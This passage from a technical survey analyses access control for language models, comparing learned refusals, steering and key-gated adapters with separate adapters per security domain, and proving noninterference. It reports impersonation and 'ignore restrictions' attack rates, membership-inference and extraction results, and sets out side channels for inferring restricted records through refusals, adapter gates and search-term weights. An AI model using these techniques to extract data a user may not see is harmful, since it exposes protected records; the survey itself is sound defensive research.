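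Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, train no parameters of the language model. From a small set of labelled examples, they compute the average activation c for each permission, which they call an anchor. When a user with permission p asks a question, the software measures how far its activation h lies from the anchor c_p. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, the software shifts the activation:

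```
h  ←  h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ (c_j − h)
```

The sum runs over the permissions j that the user lacks. With the paper's settings of α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, the first term moves h 60 per cent of the way towards the user's anchor, and the second pushes it slightly away from the others.

The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 11,000 invented office questions covering five departments. The violation rate, which reflects how often restricted terms appear in the answers, was 0.005 to 0.009 for the trained models, 0.018 to 0.033 with the rules written into the prompt, and 0.025 to 0.047 with no permission rules. Because the rate was low even without rules, it probably misses much of what a careful reader would notice. Attempts to impersonate another role are more informative. They succeeded 8.4 to 10.1 per cent of the time with the trained models and 27.8 to 31.0 per cent with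 the rules in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a rate of wrongful refusal. They set the lower threshold so that about 95 per cent of permitted requests would pass untouched and the rest would be steered or refused.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, train the correction instead of deriving it from averages. A matrix R, shared by all permissions, reduces the activation to a much shorter vector z = Rh. The more successful of their two versions then applies

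```
h  ←  h + α Rᵀ(Wz + b − z)
```

where W and b are small sets of parameters trained for the user's permission. The correction can therefore change h only in the few directions that R covers. Training adjusts it until the model's answers match those that the permission allows, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

The test used hospital administration records, with four roles and four permission levels for each. The leakage rate is the share of answers that disclosed something above the user's level:

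| Control | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| Trained correction | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In these results, Sun and colleagues report the share of permitted facts that appeared in the answers, but not wrongful refusals. For Llama, that share was 81.0 per cent with the correction and 80.7 per cent with no control, so the correction did not noticeably suppress permitted material. When users tried to persuade Llama to ignore its restrictions, leakage rose to 1.0 per cent.

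The test put the restricted text in the model's input, next to the question. If the fields of a record are already marked by sensitivity, software could delete the forbidden ones before the model reads them. The method is more useful where permitted and forbidden details are mixed in the same passage. The results don't show whether the method could make the model withhold a fact it had learned in training.

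### Secret keys and a learned router

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, keep the sensitive material in an adapter that only a key can switch on. Their system, LOCKET, has a frozen base model and at least two adapters. One is trained on the original documents, and another, called the defended adapter, is trained on a version in which software has replaced names, dates and similar details with a mask. A small network, the router, reads a secret key at the start of the prompt and chooses an adapter. If the key is wrong or missing, the router chooses the defended adapter, and the user gets an answer with those details masked instead of a refusal.

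The router is a learned component, but it reads only the activation of the key, which comes immediately after the marker that opens every input. In models of this kind, a token's activation depends only on that token and those before it, so nothing a user writes after the key can change the router's choice. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also tried all 128,259 tokens in a model's vocabulary in the key's position, and only the real key selected the adapter with the sensitive material. The router chose correctly in all their tests, so it never rejected a valid key in them.

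The remaining leaks come through the defended adapter. In one test on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, an attacker had to pick a masked person's name from 50 candidates, which gave a 2 per cent chance of guessing correctly. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the attacker succeeded 22.7 to 65.8 per cent of the time with the key and 5.3 to 11.8 per cent without it. In another test, one model had three sensitive adapters, each with its own key. A key for one body of documents helped little with the others.

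### Why an accurate refusal can still leak

Even very low error rates would not ensure that these designs achieve noninterference. Noninterference requires that what the user sees stay the same when the restricted data changes, and a model can refuse every forbidden request without meeting that requirement.

If a model's weights have learned from restricted reports, training it to refuse makes a refusal very likely but never certain, because every token keeps a nonzero probability. Suppose it gives the same refusal to the Secret analyst's question with probability 0.990 when the Top Secret archive contains a certain report, and 0.985 when it doesn't. If she knows both rates, she can ask about 5,300 times and count the other replies to infer whether the archive contains the report, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. This works even if those replies contain nothing secret.

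A separate classifier with a fixed refusal message reduces what can leak from a refused request to one bit, "allow" or "deny". That bit can still depend on restricted data. Suppose the analyst asks whether the shipping company has been involved in an arms deal. If the archive contains the Top Secret report, the system replies that she isn't cleared for the answer. Otherwise, it replies that it has no information. Both replies are correct and neither quotes anything, but she can infer from the first that a report exists. She can then ask about other companies and list those that interest the agency.

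Whether a refusal reveals a record depends on what triggers it. In the database experiment, the correct decision depends on which columns are needed to answer the question. A request for salaries is refused whether the table has a thousand rows or none, so a correct refusal reveals at most that a salary column exists. The medical and legal refusals in sudoLLM likewise depend on the subject of the question. Almheiri and colleagues, by contrast, derive their refusals from individual training questions that certain roles may not ask. A model trained this way could refuse more readily when a question resembles a restricted record, and a user might then find that record by noticing which questions the model starts to refuse.

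A system could give the same standard reply when it has no information and when the user isn't cleared to see it. This would hide the existence of a Top Secret report if both cases produced the same distribution of replies, but honest users couldn't tell whether to ask for access or look elsewhere. A standard reply is also not enough when reports at lower classification levels support a partial answer. The user must then get that partial answer, as if the Top Secret report had never been written.

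Shaaban and Elmahallawy measured how well an attacker could identify LOCKET's training documents, using a membership inference attack based on the probabilities the model gives to court documents. The score is the chance that a training document ranks above one not used in training, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack scored 0.689 with the right key and 0.628 with a wrong one. Masking the names removed less than a third of the attacker's advantage over guessing, because the defended adapter still learned the rest of each document. When they instead trained the defended adapter on the original documents with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, the score fell to 0.503.

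The router was trained on artificial prompts rather than the documents, so it was not the source of the problem. If the defended adapter had never been trained on the restricted documents in any form, a user without the key would get answers that did not depend on those documents. The router would then only be comparing a key with a stored value, which a line of ordinary code can do. Designs that choose adapters by a fixed permission check replace the router with such code.

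The Bell-LaPadula rules forbid most of these designs unless the organisation exempts the process serving the model by designating it a trusted subject. Goguen and Meseguer require a verifiable policy for each such exemption. That is hard to provide here because the available evidence for a learned refusal is an error rate on a set of test questions, and an attacker can ask questions outside that set.

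### What these designs suit

The researchers mostly don't claim that their methods guarantee security. Sun and colleagues say that theirs offers no formal security guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. Saha and colleagues likewise present theirs as an additional layer. Klisura and colleagues conclude that sensitive data still needs independent checks.

The case against separate modules is mainly practical. Zhang and colleagues argue that training and maintaining an adapter for each role takes a lot of resources, and that splitting knowledge among adapters prevents roles from sharing what they have in common. Almheiri and colleagues also prefer a single model to multiple adapters. The objection is strong against one module per role but weaker against one per security domain, because many roles can share the domain modules in different combinations.

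A better argument for this approach is that it allows finer permissions. A hospital may want an accountant to see the bill in a patient's record but not the diagnosis, which a single label on the whole record can't allow. A steered model can also leave out one detail and answer the rest of a question, where a classifier would refuse all of it. In designs that put the permissions in the prompt, an administrator can change them quickly by editing the text, without retraining.

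The lower leakage rates are real, but they are measured against systems that hold the same restricted knowledge and protect it less well, not against a model that never received that knowledge and so cannot leak it.

These designs therefore suit cases where a mistake is tolerable or where another mechanism will catch it. A model that sometimes writes a forbidden query can be used with a database that enforces its own permissions, because the database will reject the query. A public service can use learned refusals to keep medical or legal advice from people who might misuse it, since the information is available elsewhere. The agency could use these designs among people who are all cleared for everything in the model, to limit each person's answers to what their work requires. A mistake would then show someone a report they were already allowed to read.

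## A separate adapter for each security domain

A model trained to refuse still has restricted knowledge in the weights it uses to answer every user. An organisation can instead train a separate adapter on each body of restricted data and load only the adapters a user is permitted to use. When the Secret analyst asks about the shipping company, the software runs a network that no Top Secret report has influenced, so the model has nothing from those reports to reveal. Tiwari and colleagues developed this design for language models, aiming to satisfy noninterference exactly.

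### Training and loading the adapters

The design starts from a base model that developers trained on public data only. The organisation then does the following:

1. Freeze the base model's parameters, θ₀.
2. For each security domain d_j, create a new adapter e_j and train it on d_j alone.
3. Store e_j under the label of d_j.
4. When a user sends a request, look up the user's access policy and load only the adapters for the domains in it.

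Each gradient step in the training changes the adapter and nothing else:

```
e_j  ←  e_j − η ∇L(θ₀, e_j; d_j)
```

Unlike pooled training, this training updates only e_j and uses only text from d_j. In the counting model of the convoy reports, an adapter trained on the ten low reports learns p = 0.6 whether none or all of the restricted reports contain "north".

When a user has access to several domains, the system also needs a rule for choosing among the permitted adapters and combining them. Tiwari and colleagues designed rules that use only the permitted domains.

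The separate module doesn't have to be an adapter. The experiments first compared five kinds of module on the five largest domains, ranging from a complete fine-tuned copy of the model to a few small extra layers in each block. The later experiments used the extra layers because they had the fewest trainable parameters and their perplexity was at most 0.1 per cent higher than that of the complete copy. The proof would work equally well with LoRA.

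### Why the output cannot depend on restricted data

Let T stand for the training procedure and s_j for the random numbers it uses for domain j. Let F stand for everything the software does with a request, including choosing adapters, combining them and running the network. Then

```
e_j        =  T(θ₀, d_j, s_j)
M_D(a, x)  =  F(θ₀, {e_j : j in a}, a, x)
```

Take two training sets D and D′ that agree on every domain in the access policy a, and hold the random numbers fixed.

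1. The base model is the same in both cases, because its training used neither D nor D′.
2. For every domain j in a, d_j = d′_j. The training procedure therefore gets the same inputs and produces the same adapter.
3. F gets the same base model, adapters, policy and question, so it produces the same distribution of outputs.

Hence M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x) for every question x, which is the definition of noninterference.

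The argument doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks. It holds even though nobody can tell what a given parameter encodes, because the restricted parameters take no part in the calculation. It also holds however clever the user is, because the equation covers all possible questions.

Users might also compare their answers. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026), a formal treatment of models that serve people with different authority, includes coalitions of users among the threats. With separate adapters, two users who pool everything they see can learn only from domains that at least one of them is allowed to read, and they could have shared the records in those domains without the model.

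The design satisfies the Bell-LaPadula rules too. The process that trains the Secret/{A} adapter reads an Unclassified base model and Secret/{A} reports, and writes a Secret/{A} file. The process that answers an analyst cleared for Secret/{A} reads only files that her clearance dominates, so it can run at her clearance and write to her screen. It needs no exemption from the write rule as long as it doesn't also serve people with higher clearances.

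### How the conditions can fail

The proof depends on a clean base model, shared settings that don't depend on restricted data, shared parameters that no restricted domain has updated, and an access policy that the user can't change.

Suppose the agency fine-tunes its base model on the whole archive to teach it the house style, then freezes it. Every adapter now works on top of parameters that Top Secret reports have shaped, and step 1 of the proof is false. A Top Secret report misfiled as Unclassified has the same effect if the agency trains the base model on its Unclassified files. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured how much missing labels matter. They trained a base model with LoRA adapters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In one test they removed half the labels and let the base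 model learn from everything without a label. With a subject's adapter off, the model still predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training.

If the developer of the base model collected a copy of a report that had leaked onto the web, an Unclassified user may get the text from the model. The equation still holds, because changing the report in the agency's archive doesn't change the base model. The proof covers only what flows from the organisation's own domains, and many developers don't publish enough about their training data for a customer to rule out other routes.

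Settings such as the learning rate, the size of the adapters, and the number k of adapters that the software loads for each request can also carry information. If an engineer tries eight combinations on test passages from every domain and keeps the best, the choice depends on restricted passages. It can reveal at most three bits, but noninterference allows none. Tiwari and colleagues studied the effect of k on validation text from all 50 of their Reddit forums. That is harmless with public forums, but an agency that set k this way on restricted text would invalidate its proof of noninterference. It can safely tune shared settings on public data, and each adapter's own settings on data from that adapter's domain.

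Each adapter's training run should also have its own random seed. If the runs draw in turn from one generator, the amount of Top Secret text determines how many numbers the Top Secret run uses, and so which numbers the Secret run gets.

The next failure occurs when departments change parts of the model that everyone uses. Suppose each department may also adjust the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, because its reports contain code names that the base model has never seen. The agency then averages the departments' tables into one. Every user now runs a table that includes changes from every domain, and leaving out the Top Secret adapter doesn't remove the Top Secret domain's changes. If the departments also added their code names to the shared vocabulary, anyone who could inspect it could read them.

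Finally, the access policy a is an input to the system, and the equation protects only the domains that this policy excludes. If the analyst can edit the policy in her request, she can add the Top Secret domain to it. The software will then load the Top Secret adapter, and the equation will still hold. The policy therefore has to come from a login record that she can't alter, and ordinary code outside the model has to apply it.

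Even when all these conditions hold, an adapter offers no protection for its training data once the software has loaded it. *PermDoRA* (2026) describes a system that merges a user's permitted adapters into one. The paper reports an audit score of about 0.65, above the chance level of 0.5, and concludes that such merging gives no strong privacy guarantee. Such a score conflicts with the proof only if it comes from users without the adapter loaded, which would mean that one of the conditions had failed.

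### Confining knowledge inside a jointly trained network

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, resembles this design but trains a single network on all the data. The training software controls which parameters each example may update, so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in one part of the network, which developers can then delete. The usual purpose is to remove a dangerous capability, such as knowledge of virology, rather than to keep individual records secret.

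Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It divides the network into a part for the restricted subject and a part for everything else, and treats training text in three ways:

| Training text | Restricted part | General part |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | Learns | Runs but does not learn |
| Labelled as permitted | Switched off | Learns |
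| Unlabelled | Learns | Learns |

After training, the developers set the restricted part to zero. No text labeled restricted has directly updated the general part, so the isolation proof may seem to apply.

Unlabelled text runs through both parts at once, so the gradient it produces for the general part depends on what the restricted part computes, and the restricted part has learned from restricted text. Restricted data can therefore influence the general part even if all the unlabelled text is harmless. In an experiment that tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues put three quarters of the English text in the unlabelled group even when every label was correct. Both languages also updated the embeddings. With frozen embeddings and an empty unlabelled group, the method would have come close to training the parts separately.

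Roland and colleagues allow more mixing in their method, GRAM, which adds a small module for each restricted subject to a shared core. Each batch of restricted text updates the module for its subject and, with a set probability, the core as well. This probability was 0.3 in the experiments on children's stories and 0.5 in those on scientific text and code. Setting it to zero would not restore the proof, because some batches of core text run with a randomly chosen module switched on, which makes the core's gradient depend on what that module has learned.

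The mixing helps when labels are missing. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, against 0.85 for the LoRA adapters. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once labelled examples have made a module specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. An organisation with unreliable labels may therefore leak less with gradient routing than with separate adapters on a contaminated base. But a score of 0.60 still indicates considerable knowledge of the restricted subjects, and an agency whose reports are already labelled needs absorption less.

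Another approach, least-privilege language models (*No More, No Less*, 2026), limits how much of a shared network each request can use. At a lower privilege level, the network can compute fewer functions, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model refusing. However, joint training shaped the parameters that remain in use, so restricted records can affect answers at every privilege level.

### How much accuracy the early designs gave up

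Tiwari and colleagues tested separate adapters for GPT-2 on a year of comments from their 50 Reddit forums. They also tested adapters for OPT, a family of models from Meta, on 79 code repositories in five programming languages, treating each repository as a security domain. For Reddit, they drew 500 random access policies, covering every number of open domains from 1 to 50, and measured perplexity on text from all 50 forums under each policy.

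The table compares the results with those of the base model when all domains were open.

| Data | Separate adapters | Insecure pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Reddit forums | 38% lower perplexity | 48% lower |
| 79 code repositories | 44–62% lower, depending on the language | About 75% lower |

Isolation therefore kept roughly four fifths of the benefit of pooled training on Reddit, and less on code. With access to only one forum, perplexity was 11.5 per cent lower on average. Most users would gain more than this, because the figure was measured on text from all 50 forums, and an employee with access to one project will mostly ask about that project. For some policies, Tiwari and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model on all the permitted data. These models also did worse when fewer domains were open, so a lack of permitted data explains at least part of why the gain was small.

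The separate adapters added at most 1.9 per cent to response time, even with 10,000 domains to choose from. A 500-token passage took 10.6 seconds instead of 10.4. But the system ran three adapters in parallel on three processors, so it used roughly three times as much computation. Each processor also needed 12 or 13 per cent more memory.

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, tested the idea on larger models. They took pages from 21 websites, treated each site as an access category, and trained one LoRA adapter for each. The model then read the first half of a page and predicted the second half. These are the perplexities when the user had access to the page's category and when the user did not:

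| Base model | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The adapters had already trained on these pages ten times, so memorisation explains much of the difference. At a perplexity of 1.9, the rest of the page was almost predictable to the model. The table is better evidence of what a user with the wrong adapter could extract than of how much an adapter helps with new questions.

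*AdapterSwap* also makes deletion easier. To remove a document, an organisation retrains one adapter, which in these experiments had less than 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the base model. It can change a user's permission for a whole domain by editing the access policy, without any training. But if Ana alone loses access to one project file, that file no longer has the same readers as the other files in its domain, so the company has to move it to a new domain and retrain the old adapter without it.

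The isolation in *AdapterSwap* is not quite complete. The component that picks an adapter for each question was trained on sample documents from every category, and it removes the forbidden adapters only afterwards. Restricted samples can therefore affect which permitted adapter a user gets.

GPT-2 and OPT were already old when these experiments were run, and perplexity is only a rough measure of answer quality. Roland and colleagues provide more recent evidence from models of up to 5 billion parameters. They compared LoRA adapters on a frozen core with models trained from scratch without the restricted subjects. With correct labels, both approaches performed about equally well on permitted subjects and about equally badly on restricted ones, but the adapters needed only a fifth of the total training to cover five combinations of subjects. They caution that each restricted subject had little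 text, which suits small adapters. Longer training on more text might favour other methods.

### FlexOlmo and its successor

A LoRA adapter may be too small to absorb a very large archive. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses much larger modules, each with roughly 4 billion parameters. This system from the Allen Institute for AI lets several organisations contribute to one model without handing over their data.

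FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner receives a copy of a public model and adds one new expert next to the public one. The owner trains only the new expert and its part of the router, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. The frozen parts give all owners a common reference point, so experts trained separately can still work together. In a version with four data sets, average benchmark scores fell from 46.7 to 38.8 without this step.

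The router compares a token's activation x with a vector r_i for each expert:

```
score of expert i  =  r_i · x + b_i
```

where b_i is a negative number that makes the router more selective about using the expert. The owner of data set i first sets r_i to the average of vectors that represent some of its documents, and then trains it together with the expert. To combine the contributions, the software stacks the vectors into one table. To leave out a data set, it deletes the expert and its row before ranking the others. Both come only from the owner's data and the public model, so the isolation proof applies.

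With seven data sets standing in for private ones, including news, code and academic papers, FlexOlmo averaged 51.3 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert lowered scores on writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. For the version with four data sets, Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on all the data. It scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo, which scored 46.7, and 51.5 with twice as much.

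FlexOlmo has an optional last step that invalidates the proof. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers then tune all the router vectors together on those documents. The tuning uses only public text, but the private data determines which public text is selected. If an organisation later removes the news expert, the other vectors still carry some influence from the news archive. The step raised the average from 51.3 to 52.4, so an organisation that needs noninterference loses about one point by skipping it.

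The file containing a FlexOlmo expert's weights also needs protection. An extraction attack on a model with the mathematics expert loaded recovered 0.7 per cent of the mathematics documents it tried to extract, so the expert should carry the same security label as its training data.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and improves through reinforcement learning. Freezing the shared layers worked badly in these stages, they suggest, because the stages have to change broad behaviour, including attention patterns, and not just add knowledge. Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes the embeddings and output layer for instruction training and every shared layer for reinforcement learning. It then averages the resulting copies and trains a router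 on examples from all domains.

BAR scored 49.1 overall, compared with 47.8 for a model retrained on all domains in these later stages and 50.5 for one that also repeated an earlier stage. Its domains are skills such as mathematics and coding, and Morrison and colleagues did not design it to protect secrets. An agency that used BAR for this purpose would break two of the proof's conditions, because removing the mathematics expert, for example, leaves the effects of mathematics training in the averaged layers and in the router. The agency could average only the copies that a user's policy permits, but it would then have to train a router for each policy. It is therefore unclear how well an organisation could use reinforcement learning on restricted data while keeping the shared layers frozen.

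### How many adapters an organisation needs

Training one adapter per domain means that m domains need only m adapters, rather than a separate model for each of the 2^m possible access policies. For the 50 Reddit forums, 50 adapters cover all of the roughly 1.1 quadrillion possible policies.

An organisation with a strict hierarchy may not need separate adapters. If it has three levels and no compartments, it can use the three models saved during one training run, one for each level, and avoid the accuracy loss that comes from combining adapters.

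Three levels and five compartments give 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible labels, so the agency could need 96 models to serve every clearance. It would also need 96 adapters if it held reports under every label, since Secret/{A,B} reports form a different domain from Secret/{A} and Secret/{B} reports. Each report would train only one adapter, whereas with a model for each clearance, every Unclassified report would go into all 96 training runs. If no report belongs to more than one compartment, only 3 × 6 = 18 labels are in use, and 18 adapters serve all 96 clearances.

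Dividing an archive this finely leaves some domains with very little text. The agency can compensate by letting a higher adapter build on a lower one. It trains an Unclassified adapter first, freezes it, and keeps it loaded while it trains a Secret adapter. With LoRA, the weight matrix for a Secret user becomes

```
W + B_U A_U + B_S A_S
```

where the Unclassified reports determine B_U and A_U, and the Secret training changes only B_S and A_S. The Secret adapter now depends on both sets of reports, but everyone who may load it can read both. It can use what the Unclassified adapter has learned about ships and ports, and needs to learn only what the Secret reports add.

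The reverse order fails because an Unclassified adapter trained with the Secret one loaded would depend on Secret reports. Its label would rise to Secret, and Unclassified users could no longer load it. The label would also rise if an engineer adjusted the Unclassified adapter because it worked poorly with the Secret one. In general, one adapter may build on another only if its label dominates the other's. A Secret/{A,B} adapter may build on the Secret/{A} and Secret/{B} adapters, but those two may not build on each other.

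Building each adapter on the ones below it means that deletion requires more retraining. To remove an Unclassified report, the agency must retrain the Unclassified adapter and every adapter built on it, whereas removing a Top Secret report never requires changing the adapters below.

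## Choosing adapters and documents by clearance

The isolation proof for separate adapters covers everything the software does with a request, including how it decides which adapters to load. An analyst might have access to 50 domains, but loading 50 adapters takes a lot of computation. When Tiwari and colleagues ran all 50 of their Reddit adapters at once, the results were worse than with only the few most relevant ones, even when they weighted each adapter by its relevance. Software that retrieves documents also has to choose, because every passage lengthens the model's input. Either choice can reveal restricted data, even if the user is allowed to read everything the software selects.

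### How a permitted choice can leak

Suppose the Secret analyst is allowed to use two adapters, one trained on reports about shipping and one on reports about the arms trade. For each question, a small network called a gate picks one of them. The agency trained this gate on its whole archive, including the Top Secret report that ties the shipping company to an arms deal. Because of that report, the gate picks the arms adapter instead of the shipping adapter when she asks about the company. She is allowed to read every document used to train both adapters, but an answer full of arms-contract vocabulary lets her guess what the Top Secret report is about.

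Mixture-of-experts models usually have a gate of this kind, and Tiwari and colleagues reject such gates when noninterference is required. Deleting the forbidden adapters from the gate's ranking doesn't help, because the restricted reports have already affected how the gate ranks the permitted adapters. The selector in AdapterSwap has this flaw. FlexOlmo's router avoids it if the developers skip the optional joint tuning.

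The proof requires that the choice of adapters and documents depend only on the question, the access policy, public data and the permitted domains. The Bell-LaPadula rules lead to the same condition. A gate trained on the whole archive carries the join of all the archive's labels, so a process running at the analyst's clearance may not read it.

### Three gates that need no training

Tiwari and colleagues designed three gates that rank adapters by fixed calculations instead of a trained network. Each returns up to k adapters.

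The known-label gate works when the user can name the domain that her question concerns, for example because she is writing a report for a particular project. In advance, the software tests every adapter on a little text from every domain and records the perplexities in a table, with a row for each domain's text and a column for each adapter. When a request arrives, it does the following:

1. Check that the user may read the domain she named, and stop with an error if she may not.
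2. Take the row for that domain.
3. Delete the columns for adapters she may not use.
4. Return the k adapters with the lowest perplexity.

Each remaining entry depends only on text the user may read and an adapter she may use, so restricted data can't affect the choice. But the complete table contains restricted information. For example, the perplexity of the Secret/{B} adapter on Secret/{A} text belongs under Secret/{A,B}, the join of the two labels. If the agency stores each entry under the join of its adapter's label and its text's label, the gate can run at the user's clearance.

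The software should give the same error for a forbidden domain as for one that doesn't exist. Otherwise, the analyst could test guesses at the names of secret projects. The formal definition doesn't cover this leak because it compares data sets with the same list of domains.

The pairwise gate handles questions without a named domain. It uses BERT, a public model that turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and averages these vectors over a text. The software computes one such average v_j for each domain in advance. For each request, it then does the following:

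1. Compute the average v for a sample of the user's input.
2. Compare v with the vector of each permitted domain by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Add a bonus for domains with more training text.
4. Return the k adapters with the highest scores.

If n_j is the number of training samples in domain j, the score is

```
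score_j  =  (v · v_j) / (|v| |v_j|)  +  λ n_j / (sum of n_i over permitted domains i)
```

The bonus is there because an adapter trained on more text sometimes predicts better even when its domain is a slightly worse match. The sum has to leave out restricted domains. Suppose the user may read two domains, and λ is 0.4, the value Tiwari and colleagues used:

| Permitted domain | Similarity | Samples | Score, permitted samples only | Score if 850 restricted samples also count |
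|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ports | 0.50 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Weather | 0.60 | 50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

With the correct sum, the gate selects the Ports adapter regardless of the restricted archive's size. If the sum included all domains, adding 850 restricted samples would switch the choice to Weather, and the user could learn something about the size of the archive.

The pairwise gate needs a fair amount of text. Tiwari and colleagues could identify many of the Reddit forums from 128 tokens, but a few similar ones needed up to 8,000. An analyst's question may be only 20 tokens long, so the gate will sometimes choose a poor adapter, which reduces accuracy but doesn't leak anything.

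The cluster gate is meant for systems with so many domains that comparing the question with each one takes too long. In advance, the software divides the vectors of all m domains into clusters of similar domains. For each request, it then does the following:

1. Compute the centre of each cluster from the permitted domains in it.
2. Find the cluster whose centre is most similar to v, ignoring clusters without a permitted domain.
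3. Rank the permitted domains in that cluster as the pairwise gate does, and return up to k adapters.

### A flaw in the cluster gate

Tiwari and colleagues state that their gates ensure noninterference. They recompute the cluster centres for each request so that restricted domains can't influence which cluster is nearest. But the software has already used the restricted domains' vectors to group the domains into clusters.

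A small example, which is not in the paper, shows that this breaks the guarantee. Suppose each domain is a point on a line, and closer points are more similar. The user is cleared to read the domains at 0, 4 and 9. Her question is at 7, and the software forms two clusters and looks for two adapters. One more domain is restricted, and its position depends on its text.

| Position of restricted domain | Clusters | Centres of permitted domains | Adapters chosen |
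|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {0, 4} and {9, 10} | 2 and 9 | 9 |
| −20 | {−20} and {0, 4, 9} | None and 4.33 | 9 and 4 |

In the first case, the centre at 9 is nearest to the question, and its cluster has only one permitted domain. In the second, all three permitted domains are in the same cluster, so the software also loads the adapter at 4. The question, the policy and the permitted data are the same in both cases, but the user gets answers from different sets of adapters. Common clustering methods produce these groups, and the result is the same with cosine similarity if the positions are angles in degrees. In step 3 of the isolation proof, F now also takes the list of clusters as input, and that list depends on restricted data.

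In the experiments, the clusters likewise covered all 50 forums regardless of the user's policy. The leak is probably small in practice, because a domain's vector is an average over all its text. One new report in a large domain would barely move the vector, and most movements wouldn't change any cluster. But creating a new compartment could rearrange the clusters at once, and noninterference rules out even small leaks.

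The agency could fix this by clustering only the permitted vectors, once for each access policy in use. In the example, this always gives {0, 4} and {9}, so the software chooses the adapter at 9 wherever the restricted domain lies. Alternatively, the agency could take fixed cluster centres from public text and assign each domain to the nearest one. Each domain's cluster would then depend only on its own vector, and one set of clusters would serve all users.

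Most organisations can use the pairwise gate. In the timing tests it searched 10,000 domains in 0.16 seconds, a small part of the time needed for a long answer. It was also more accurate than the cluster gate, by an average of 3 per cent on Reddit and 9 per cent on Python code. Clustering becomes important at around a million domains, far more than the agency has. At that size the pairwise gate took 17 seconds and the cluster gate as little as 0.15.

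### Filtering documents before or after ranking

The same condition applies to retrieval. At about the same time as Tiwari and colleagues, Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, defined noninterference for systems that retrieve documents. In their scheme, the label of a document is the set of people who may read it. Write D_U for the documents that everyone in a group U may read, and x for the question. The system f satisfies noninterference if it has the form

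```
f(x, D, U)  =  g(x, D_U)
```

where g includes both the search software and a model trained on public data. Because g receives only D_U, changing any other document can't change its output. U can be a group, so the formula also covers an answer that several people will read, such as the email Alice's assistant drafts for Bob.

The formula applies the permission filter before the search. Some systems apply it afterwards, because they can then add it to existing search software without changing the index. Suppose such a system ranks the whole archive, takes the five best passages, and removes those that the analyst may not read. If a list of sources under the answer shows her that two are left, she knows that three restricted passages were among the best matches for her question. She can then change one word of the question at a time to find out which company or port the restricted passages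 mention.

Filtering late also makes her answers worse. She may be allowed to read the sixth, seventh and eighth passages, but the model never receives them. The software could continue down the ranking until it has five permitted passages. That would restore the missing passages and hide the count, but the search might take longer when many restricted documents match, so its duration could still reveal that they exist.

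Some systems retrieve documents by following links between them, and checking clearance only on the final results can leak information. Suppose an analyst cleared only for Secret searches for a shipping company. A Secret report on the company links to a Top Secret report, which links to a Secret report on a port. The analyst may read the report on the port, but its appearance in her results reveals that something connects the company with the port. Retrieval Pivot, listed in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), checks permission at every link, so the search would stop before the Top Secret report.

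### Leaks through word statistics

Even when a search returns only permitted documents, restricted ones can affect their order. Keyword search gives more weight to rare words, since they distinguish documents better. If n of N documents contain a word, its usual weight is

```
w  =  ln(N / n)
```

Suppose the archive has 900 low documents, 9 of which contain the code name "Halcyon". The word's weight is ln(900/9) = 4.61. The agency then adds 100 restricted documents, 91 of which contain the word, and its weight falls to ln(1,000/100) = 2.30.

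An analyst who searches for "Halcyon convoy" can notice the difference. Suppose 45 low documents and no restricted ones contain "convoy". Two low reports of the same length each contain one of the two words once, so their scores depend only on the weights:

| Low report contains | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "Halcyon" | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| "convoy" | 3.00 | 3.10 |

The reports swap places. If the software passes only the top result to the language model, the model's answer now draws on a different report. A filter that removes every restricted document from the results doesn't prevent this.

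*A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005) describes this leak for file search on shared computers and shows that a user who can create files can use it to count the restricted files that contain a chosen word. She creates one file containing the chosen word and 1,000 files containing a made-up word, then searches for both words. If the first file ranks above the others, no more than 1,000 files contain the chosen word. She repeats the search with different numbers of files containing the made-up word, halving the range each time, and finds the exact count after about ten searches. If the software displays its scores, she needs even fewer.

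Büttcher and Clarke give the example of an industrial spy who monitors the names of chemicals to learn which ones a company is using in a new process. If the software can also rank documents by whole phrases, the spy can recover text. She starts with a phrase she knows is in a restricted file, tries possible next words until one gives a count above zero, and then does the same for the word after that.

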